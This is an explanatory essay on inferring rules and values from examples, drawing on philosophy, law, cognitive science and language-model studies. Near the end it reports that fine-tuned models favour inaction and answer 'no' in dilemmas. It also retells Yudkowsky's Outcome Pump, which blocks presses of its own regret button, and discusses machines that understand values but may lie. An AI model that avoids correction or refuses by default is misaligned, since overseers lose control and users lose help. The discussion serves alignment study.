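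John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) argues against the theory that "cruel" combines a neutral description with a negative attitude to whatever fits it. If that theory were right, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, someone could master the description without sharing the attitude. McDowell answered that there may be no such description to master. An outsider could have a very long list of acts that people call cruel, all described in neutral terms, and still find no pattern that lets them classify a new act. The acts have their cruelty in common, but perhaps only someone who understands what is bad about cruelty can see it. Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness".

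Defenders of the claim that values are shapeless have argued for less than its reputation suggests. Väyrynen points out that McDowell only meant to remove a prejudice against the claim, and that the strongest conclusion anyone seems to have explicitly defended is that values may, for all we know, be shapeless.

McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, a principle philosophers call supervenience. This constraint is very weak, since all 65,536 rules in the smile example satisfy it, including those with no pattern. Each rule gives only one verdict for each description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that supervenience alone does not yield moral principles. The generalisations it guarantees are very long lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail,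 that explain nothing.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the stronger claim that right acts must share a descriptive pattern, even if no one can state it. In their example, someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and judge it right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again. At each step, a plain description of what happened leads to the moral judgment. People learn words like "right" from a finite number of such cases, then apply them to new acts. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the old cases would be no guide to new ones, and learning the word would be like memorising a list of random numbers to predict the next. Since people do learn it, the three concluded that there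 must be a pattern.

Their opponents were particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles. The best known is Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a feature that favours an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it or a reason to keep quiet. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, describes Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if it turns out to be stolen.

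This does not by itself rule out a pattern. In the smile example, a teacher who thought that consent mattered only for living things treated consent much as Dancy treats borrowing. That teacher's rule could be stated in one sentence, even though no list of required attributes could express it. To rule out a pattern, particularists must also claim that the exceptions never run out.

Dancy had answered the charge about learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). People may well learn moral concepts from instances, but it doesn't follow that the instances must be alike in a way that only a believer in principles could accept. On Dancy's view, experience of cases gives people something more like a checklist of features that may matter. Someone who has dealt with a stolen book, for example, will know to ask where the next book came from. It is less clear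 how a beginner acquires such a checklist. Nate Jackson (2016) accepts that particularism would face a serious objection if it couldn't make sense of moral education, and turns to John Dewey's work on education for help.

Gilbert Harman suggested a possible mechanism in *Moral particularism and transduction*. A learner can go straight from old cases to a verdict on a new one, without first settling on a general rule. Statisticians call this transduction, and Harman notes that it can work better than generalising first. Suppose a learner in the smile example has to judge only three of the 14 unseen cases. It then chooses between eight possible sets of verdicts instead of 16,384 rules. But each set follows from 2,048 of those rules, so counting rules does not favour any set, and the learner still needs some sense of which new cases resemble which old ones. Harman left open whether people reason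 this way. Dancy also pointed to neural networks as a model of judging without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* reports trials of simple networks on moral cases and casts doubt on that suggestion.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that something must carry over from old cases to new ones, but their argument doesn't show that every learner could find it. Children who learn the word "cruel" already know what it is like to be hurt or left out, so they come to the examples with a sense of what matters in them. McDowell's outsider has the same examples but lacks that sense. The outsider may need vastly more cases to find the pattern that lets the child learn the word, or may never find it in the terms used to describe the cases. Blackburn, replying to McDowell, made a related point about comedy. Funny things may have nothing in common except that they make people laugh,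 so a learner would do better to study people's reactions than the jokes themselves.

Väyrynen argues that "red", "horse" and "painful" may be just as shapeless as values, since no one can say what all horses have in common without relying on the idea of a horse. Children still learn "horse", so the lack of a definition is poor evidence that examples can't teach a concept. It is better evidence that the learner needs a good deal more than the examples.

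### Verdicts that no one has given

The argument from learning starts from the fact that people largely agree about new cases, so it has much less force where they disagree. The example of ancient Greece and life support in *Magical Categories* refers to a real dispute. Terri Schiavo, a woman in Florida, suffered severe brain damage in 1990 and lived for 15 years with a feeding tube. Her husband wanted doctors to remove it, and her parents fought to keep it in. She died in 2005, after the courts sided with her husband.

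*Magical Categories* describes a teacher's labels as a shadow of what the teacher was thinking about. If the Greeks never considered a question, their labels contain no information about it, so even a perfect method of induction could not recover an answer from those labels.

The history of medicine suggests how examples can leave a new case undecided. For thousands of years, a dying person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so a definition of death based on any of the three would have fitted nearly every case. Ventilators then made it possible to keep a patient's breathing and heartbeat going after brain function had permanently stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors treat permanent loss of brain function as death, partly on the grounds that the old criteria burdened families and hospitals and caused disputes over organs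 for transplant. This was a new judgment rather than one doctors had always held, so a teacher who had thought to include such a case among the older examples would have had no settled answer to give for it.

Yudkowsky's example makes the gap look wider than it is, because photographs record so little. The Greeks also left speeches, plays and medical writings that deal with suicide and with what doctors owe the dying, and a learner could reason from those. The Florida courts themselves relied mainly on an old consideration, which was what Schiavo would have wanted. Yet Americans who had the whole record still disagreed bitterly. In a case like this, there may be no intended rule for a learner to discover until someone has thought the case through.

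### Vehicles in the park

Judges regularly have to decide cases that no one foresaw. In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. To decide a case in the penumbra, a judge needs some ground beyond the meaning of the word.

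The US Supreme Court had faced the question about aeroplanes in 1931. A man named McBoyle had been convicted of transporting a stolen plane, under a statute about stolen motor vehicles. Congress had defined these as cars, trucks, wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes treated the listed vehicles as examples, inferred that Congress meant vehicles that run on land, and overturned the conviction.

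Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year. He imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Fuller concluded that even the core cases depend on what a rule is for. He also considered a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man has nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule was meant for the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

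The purpose behind a rule can be incomplete. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart wrote that lawmakers suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet in the park. They had not considered whether they wanted it at the expense of children with electric toy cars, so they had no settled aim on that question until someone brought one to the park. Whoever decides the case makes the aim more definite. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about life support, on a smaller scale.

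Courts that work from precedents must also find the rule in the cases. Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948) follows a series of decisions about who can sue the maker of a faulty product. American courts in the nineteenth century generally allowed only the maker's own customer to sue. In 1852 New York's highest court made an exception for a patient who had taken poison that a supplier had labelled as dandelion extract. The court then refused to extend the exception to a flawed circular saw wheel or an exploding boiler, but later allowed claims over a collapsed scaffold and an exploding coffee urn.

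MacPherson sued Buick because a wheel had broken on a car he had bought from a dealer, and New York's highest court decided the case in 1916. The precedents could be read as making manufacturers liable to strangers only for things that are dangerous by nature, like poison, or for anything likely to injure people if badly made. Judge Benjamin Cardozo chose the second reading and extended the exception to cars. The boiler decision was hard to reconcile with that reading, since a badly made boiler is dangerous. Cardozo distinguished it, which means he pointed to a difference that made it inapplicable. The boiler's buyer had tested it, and the maker had known that its own test would not be the last. The dissenting judge read the same decisions and would have found for Buick.

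In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares this kind of reasoning with the training of AI systems. Precedents guide a judge much as training data guides a model, and in both cases several rules may fit the past equally well. Judges choose between them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. Caputo sees a counterpart to this in Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, and in methods where a model reasons from a store of decided cases.

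A court also has much more to work with than a learner given only labels. As Caputo notes, judges give reasons for their decisions, and later judges use those reasons when they apply a precedent. Cardozo could set the boiler case aside because the earlier court had recorded that the buyer tested the boiler. A learner told only that the boiler's maker won and the urn's maker lost could not have known that the test mattered.

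## How do people infer a rule from a few cases?

People can learn a great deal from examples alone, without the reasons that judges can consult in earlier decisions. Suppose a computer program accepts only some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Someone learns that it accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64, and has to say which other numbers it will accept. Most people immediately think of powers of two, although "even numbers" and "numbers below 70" fit the examples equally well.

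Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), gave eight people puzzles of this kind and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave ratings close to certainty for powers of two and close to zero for everything else. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no obvious mathematical rule, they expected numbers of about that size, and their ratings fell below a half for numbers more than two or three below 16 or above 23.

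### Why "powers of two"?

Tenenbaum's explanation is that people treat the examples as random draws from the numbers the program accepts. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so if the rule were "even numbers", each would have a 1/50 chance of being drawn. There are only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so under that rule each has a chance of 1/6. Four examples therefore favour "powers of two" by

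(1/6)^4 ÷ (1/50)^4 = (50/6)^4 ≈ 4,800 to 1.

Tenenbaum called this the size principle. Among the rules that fit the examples, those that accept fewer cases get more support, and their advantage multiplies with every example. After the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, "multiples of ten" is favored over "multiples of five" by 2^4, or 16 to 1.

The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because it favours rules that nobody proposes. "Powers of two except 32" accepts five numbers instead of six, so the four examples favour it over "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. They favour "these four numbers and no others" over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. Nobody proposes these rules because nobody thought them plausible to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds a learner gave two rules beforehand by the odds from the examples. Someone who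 started out thinking "powers of two" a thousand times as likely as the version without 32 will still favour it by about 500 to 1.

These prior expectations are a form of inductive bias, and the size principle can't explain generalization without them. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that if a learner considered every possible set equally likely in advance, its best guess would always be the set of examples it had already seen.

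Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 candidate rules. Half of its prior belief goes to mathematical properties, such as being odd, square or a multiple of seven, and half to ranges of consecutive numbers. The candidates don't include "powers of two except 32". To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the weights of the fitting rules that include it, which explains why people are sometimes certain and sometimes hesitant. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" has nearly all the weight. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the range from 16 to 23 is favored over the range from 15 to 24 by only 2.4 to 1, and many similar ranges share the weight, so confidence declines gradually with distance from the examples. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version that ignored how many numbers each rule covers and 47% for one that always chose the smallest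 fitting rule.

Eight people are a small sample, and Tenenbaum wrote the list of rules by hand. The model shows that someone with roughly these expectations would answer as people do, but it doesn't explain where those expectations come from. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) removes the need for a handwritten list by having a language model propose rules in ordinary English and weighing them with a Bayesian calculation. The proposals depend on what the language model learned from human writing.

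### Three Dalmatians

A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals or that one pet. Xu and Tenenbaum studied how people choose among these meanings. They showed 22 adults photographs of one or three objects with an invented name, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. They also ran a version with toys for 36 children aged three and four, who helped a puppet that spoke another language.

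The table's examples are dogs, but the percentages are averages over all three categories. They show how often people extended the new word to objects of the same everyday kind, such as other breeds of dog, and to the wider category, such as other animals.

| Examples given | Adults: other breeds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other breeds of dog | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
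| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The second and third Dalmatians rule out no meaning that the first one allowed. Yet adults were far less willing to call a Labrador a fep after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, as the size principle predicts. If "fep" meant any dog, three randomly chosen feps would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians. Hearing the word more often doesn't explain the change in the children, because they heard it three times in both cases, with the experimenter naming the single toy three times and each of the three toys once.

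Adults and children drew different conclusions from one example. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned from long experience that a new noun usually names an everyday kind such as "dog". So a teacher who shows only one example relies heavily on what the learner already expects. Three well-spread examples bring adults' and children's conclusions closer together.

### When someone chose the examples

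Most teachers don't pick examples at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three ways of choosing examples. Someone may pick any object at random and say whether it fits the rule. The size principle doesn't apply then, because the choice doesn't depend on the rule. Someone may instead pick at random from the things that fit the rule, as Tenenbaum assumed. Or a teacher may pick the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right rule.

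In the third case, the learner can reason about the teacher's choice. Suppose a teacher could use any of three pairs of examples for a rule. Two of the pairs also fit one other rule each, and the third fits only the intended one. A learner who assumes the examples are random, and considers all the rules equally likely beforehand, would be 50% confident in the intended rule after either ambiguous pair and certain after the clear one. A teacher who chooses pairs in proportion to that confidence will show the clear pair half the time and each ambiguous pair a quarter of the time. A learner who expects this can draw a stronger conclusion, which changes the teacher's best choice, and this repeats until the learner's conclusions and the teacher's choices stop changing.

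Shafto and colleagues used a game to test how people infer a rule from examples. A teacher marked points on a board to show a learner where a hidden rectangle lay. Teachers put most of their "inside" points in the corners and nearly all their "outside" points just beyond the edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. A learner needs six points, two inside and four outside, to be certain of the rectangle, but one who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two.

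This trust can mislead the learner. In another experiment, people saw three "widgets", boxes containing lines of varying length, and judged which other lines could be widgets. Some saw widgets that an earlier participant had chosen for teaching, often one short, one medium and one long. Others saw a random selection. The experimenters told some people in each group the truth about how the widgets were chosen and told others the opposite. People accepted the narrowest range of lengths when they saw random widgets but believed that a teacher had chosen them. Random widgets tend to be of middling length, and these people seem to have thought that the teacher was using the small spread to mark the limits.

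A lodger could make the same mistake at the fridge. Suppose the owner holds up only the sour milk, the slimy ham and the mouldy yoghurt. A lodger who thinks the owner chose them carefully may leave a rotten lettuce where it is, since an owner who wanted vegetables thrown out could have held one up. But if the owner grabbed the nearest three items, the lodger can't infer anything from the lack of vegetables among them. Shafto and colleagues also report that preschool children explored less after a demonstration by a knowledgeable teacher than after the same demonstration by someone who knew little, as if the teacher had already shown them everything worth finding.

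The sample-size formula assumes that training examples are independent random draws, but people who are trying to be helpful don't choose examples that way. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught text patterns by giving strings that did or didn't match. Their examples came in related clusters, which could help a learning program designed to use them.

### What good examples cannot teach

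The number game and the word experiments used only positive examples, meaning cases that the rule accepts. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that for some classes of rule, no number of positive examples is enough to guarantee that a learner identifies the right rule. Gold was interested in how children learn grammar. They hear many correct sentences but may get little information about which sentences are wrong.

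In Gold's setup, a learner sees positive examples one at a time and guesses a rule after each one. Examples can come in any order and can repeat, but everything the rule accepts must appear eventually. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right rule and never changes that guess.

Suppose the rule is either "all whole numbers" or some finite list of whole numbers. The teacher shows the number 1 again and again. The learner must eventually guess "only 1", because otherwise it would fail if that were the rule. The teacher then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "only 1 and 2", then adds 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so this sequence is a valid way to teach "all whole numbers", but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that avoids this by settling on "all whole numbers" will get some finite list wrong.

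Negative examples solve the problem. If the teacher goes through all the numbers and says yes or no to each, the learner can guess "all whole numbers" until the first no. After that, it guesses only the numbers that have received a yes so far. Whichever rule is correct, the learner will eventually guess it and keep that guess.

The smile example has the same problem, because no number of willing, smiling people would contradict the rule that a smile is enough. Good examples can show that a rule is too narrow, but only a bad example can show that it is too broad.

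Positive examples can still be useful despite Gold's proof, which relies on a teacher who can hold back most of the numbers for as long as it takes to fool the learner. If the teacher drew examples at random from everything the rule accepts, long runs of 1 would be very unlikely under "all whole numbers", so under the size principle they could count as evidence for a shorter list. Xu and Tenenbaum describe the principle as a softer version of an older idea in language research, that a learner should always guess the smallest rule that fits. The principle gives only probabilities, so four powers of two make "even numbers" unlikely but don't rule it out, as learning that the program rejects 6 would.

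### 2, 4, 6

People can also go wrong when they can test their own guesses. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one followed the rule, and announce the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only six people were right at their first announcement, though 21 eventually found the rule.

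Many people first guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with triples that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was yes each time, but these triples also fitted the real rule. People whose first announced rule was right had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announced rule was wrong.

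Psychologists took this as a sign of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha offered a more forgiving interpretation, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets it out case by case. Testing a triple that fits the guess can reveal that the guess is too broad. If someone guesses "any three even numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two", the triple 10, 4, 8 fits the guess but gets a no. The strategy fails only when the guess lies entirely inside the real rule, as it did in Wason's task. Then only a triple outside the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show the mistake.

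The size principle offers another defence of Wason's participants. With whole numbers up to 100, there are 161,700 increasing triples but only 48 triples of even numbers that go up by two. If 2, 4, 6 were a random example of the rule, it would favour the narrow rule by almost 3,400 to 1. Wason had picked an unusually regular example of a very loose rule, so a sensible inference led people to the wrong rule. This excuses their first guess, but not their decision to announce it before trying any triples that broke it.

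### Do language models infer the same rules?

Language models tend to make the same mistake in tests. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models look for hidden rules about triples of numbers. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tried more triples that didn't fit their current guess generally did better. Instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as trying a triple with an opposite property, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

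Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories of words instead, partly because models have probably read about Wason's task. A model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule was "animals". The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. The models that didn't reason at length before answering found the rule in at most 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests fitted their current guess. The rules in both studies differed from Wason's, so these success rates can't be compared directly with those of the 29 people.

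In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared OpenAI's o1-mini with people on the number game, using 255 sets of examples for which other researchers had already published people's answers. After seeing one number, people also accepted nearby numbers or some that shared a property with it, such as other multiples of five. o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Its answers were closest to those of a learner that has no prior expectations and picks the rule that makes the examples most probable. After one example, that rule accepts only the number shown. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the predictions of Tenenbaum's model about as closely as people's did. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

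Newer models can err in the other direction. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models, released up to April 2026, with people on 258 psychology experiments. In one number puzzle, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of eleven people thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten attempts, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Most people's answer was reasonable, because the range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers while the puzzle has 50 odd numbers. The three examples therefore favour the range over the odd-number rule by 8 to 1, before accounting for prior expectations.

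Wu and colleagues chose that puzzle because the disagreement was stark, but most of their experiments were about other kinds of everyday reasoning. Across all the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. The same comparison between two groups of people would give about 93%. Larger models generally came closer to people's answers than smaller ones.

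Answers also varied more from person to person than across one model's repeated attempts. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, and Claude Opus's only 10%. A teacher who asked a model like Claude Opus about 41 several times would get a yes each time, with no hint that the examples had left the question open. However, when Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people's answers would be distributed, its predictions were much closer to the real distribution than its own repeated answers were. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, the typical gap in the text experiments was 0.11 for its predictions and 0.29 for its repeated answers.

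## What do people leave unsaid, and do AI systems know it?

The owner of the flat gave the lodger six verdicts on food, but never said to leave the shelves in the fridge or to shut the door afterwards. Anyone who has used a fridge knows to do both. A learner without that experience can infer little from what goes unsaid, because people leave out what is obviously forbidden, what is obviously required and what they don't care about.

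### A mother in a burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English, so its owner points it at a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but it automatically avoids any future in which someone presses the button, so a burning beam flattens the owner before they can reach it.

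If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The owner wants her alive, but also unburned and not terrified, and would prefer to keep the family dog but would accept its death to save her. Each prohibition adds one more judgement to the wish, bringing it closer to a list of judgements on every possible future. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

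Whether the pump is likely to cause the explosion depends on how strongly the wish favours greater distance. The pump changes the odds between two outcomes in proportion to their chances of escaping a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has 1%, a fair coin lands tails 99 times out of 100. Suppose that without the pump there is a one in five chance that firefighters carry the mother to safety, and a one in ten million chance that an explosion throws her clear. The rescue is then two million times as likely as the explosion. A wish that treated every distance over 100 metres alike would leave those odds unchanged. The explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if its extra distance makes it more than two million times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset.

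A modest wish therefore avoids freak outcomes, but it doesn't prevent common bad ones. If the owner sets no deadline, the mother may be most likely to leave the building on a stretcher, after the fire has killed her.

### Why nobody mentions the gas main

A person asked to help the mother might refuse, but would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky explains that the wish sounds safe because people don't consider plans they would find appalling, so they see no need to exclude them.

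The essay describes how some biologists once argued that if natural selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their own breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals instead evolved to eat each other, especially immature females. It is easy to see afterwards that cannibals leave more descendants than animals that give up breeding, but the biologists had looked only for solutions they would have chosen themselves.

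People also rely on leaving things out when they cooperate. In 1980 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. Someone who proposes walking upstream to a bridge has misunderstood the puzzle, although nothing in it rules out a bridge, a helicopter or a leak in the boat. A puzzle that excluded everything of this kind would never end. *Value is complex and fragile*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 while running Yudkowsky's institute, makes the same point with a cake recipe, which contains no instruction to avoid squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas.

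The meaning of even a single word can depend on this background. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores imagine someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true and would be a good one for someone worried about humidity, but it is useless to someone who is thirsty.

### Writing common sense down

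One way to give an AI system the background knowledge people leave unsaid is to write it out by hand. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc, whose staff wrote everyday facts in a logical language so that a program could reason with them. After more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held about 25 million rules and facts. In a well-known failure, Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Its facts included that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as one object, "FredWhileShaving", which did have some, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

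The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who also told the tank story, had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that projects of this kind would fail. A fact is useful only to someone who can tell when it matters. If a programmer adds a rule for when it matters, the program needs another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because their background is mostly skill they acquire by having bodies and growing up among other people, not a list of facts.

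Language models have weakened half of this objection, because they acquired much of the background from text without having a body or a childhood. As Dreyfus would have advised, nobody wrote that background down for them as rules.

### What language models know

AI models improved quickly on HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense. The task was to choose the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday events. People chose correctly more than 95% of the time and the best models at the time less than 48%. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 also scored 95%.

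In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing moral common sense. Some are short stories in which someone either did or didn't do something clearly wrong. A network called RoBERTa judged about 90% of these stories correctly, but only about 63% of a harder set, selected because earlier models had got them wrong. Part of its success on the ordinary set must therefore have come from patterns that didn't hold in the harder one.

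In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. People agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on new cases. It could handle some changes of context, judging that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was acceptable, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child was wrong. But when members of the public asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi answered that one should. A plausible explanation is that "if it makes everybody happy" had accompanied good verdicts in its examples, as smiles did in Hibbard's proposal. The team's 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reports that Delphi generalised better than ordinary language models of its time, but had absorbed social biases and had little awareness of other cultures.

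Current models don't make errors as crude as Delphi's in ordinary conversation. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans who read both rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and fluent writing may explain some of the difference.

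Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found two biases in AI models that a reader of one answer would miss. They gave several models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans. The models chose inaction over action more often than people did. In a further study with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. Someone who asks such a model whether to report a colleague may be told no, and then told no again when asking whether to keep quiet. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Versions of the models without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots didn't show these biases in the same way, so the fine-tuning probably caused them, rather than the human writing the models had learned from.

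AI systems also have gaps in practical common sense. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The unstated fact is that the car has to be there. Most of the 53 models tested by the company Opper recommended walking, and some added that it was healthier. Walking usually makes sense for short distances, and the models followed that pattern in a case where it didn't apply. More than a quarter of the people who answered the same question also chose walking.

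### A small, pale fellow

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on value learning for many years, thinks these lapses have a common cause. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) proposes a research programme for extending human values to new situations. An earlier essay in the series describes a trial with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026.

The trial used a disguised version of an old joke. Plato is said to have defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes is said to have held up a plucked chicken in reply. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the description and that excluding him would be wrong.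 Claude sided with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to the Diogenes story and suggested that a plucked bird would have made a better objection, but it did not consider that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

Armstrong thinks models reason well with the concepts a description gives them but don't notice when the description itself is the problem; a person who watched the scene would have seen a chicken.

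This was one informal trial with one prompt, and Armstrong reports no comparison with people. Many human readers would probably have given Claude's answer, since "he" and "fellows" normally refer to people, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading. Claude's moral judgement was also sound given what it was told, because being small, pale or slow doesn't make anyone less human. If Claude failed, it was in not being suspicious of the description. That could still matter a great deal for a system that acts on other people's descriptions, because a dishonest person can describe slavery as a mutual arrangement.

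### Understanding and caring

Despite these lapses, models have far more information about what people want than the Outcome Pump did. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to worry less. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that it is, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had portrayed one part of the problem as harder than it turned out to be.

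Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding what people value and reporting it. A machine might understand but lie or stay silent. If it reliably reports how good an outcome is when asked, engineers have a value function that they can inspect and could in principle give to another system as a goal. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to doing this about as well as an average person. It also usually did what its users meant, whereas the machines in the older stories followed their instructions to a disastrous extreme. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone at the institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

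In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people will approve of had always seemed the easy part. On this view, the complexity of human wishes matters because the machine's preferences must capture all of it, and a machine can predict something perfectly without preferring it. Soares added that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does falls far short of identifying what a very powerful system could safely pursue. Bensinger wrote that the institute had never considered a readable value function an important part of the problem.

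The older texts don't fully support either side. In favour of the institute, Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that the machine's intelligence was irrelevant, and Soares's 2015 report already distinguished understanding a goal from sharing it. The burning-building essay can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand a wish, because the device in it has no mind. Yudkowsky made this point in a note he added in 2024, and explained that the essay is about how much information human values contain.

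Other passages support Barnett. In 2008 *Magical Categories* described "the real problem of Friendly AI" as communicating what a category like "good" covers. Muehlhauser warned in 2012 that a mind that didn't evolve with us "won't share our common sense". In a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, Soares divided the critical work between designing a good process for learning values and connecting the result properly to the system that acts on it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that designing the learning process was never important.

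The institute's researchers also expected AI systems to master language late. In 2010, when someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky replied "Well said". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them foresaw models with GPT-4's command of language arriving so early. Their early arrival is good news, because if machines had understood people only once they were too powerful to correct, that understanding would have come too late to help in training them.

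How much this knowledge helps is a separate question. One commenter summed up Barnett's position by saying that a very short program can now point to human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Another replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. The comparison is partly unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a model could be part of the system and have access to everything the system is considering. Still, the two programs are alike in that neither makes the system act on the answer.

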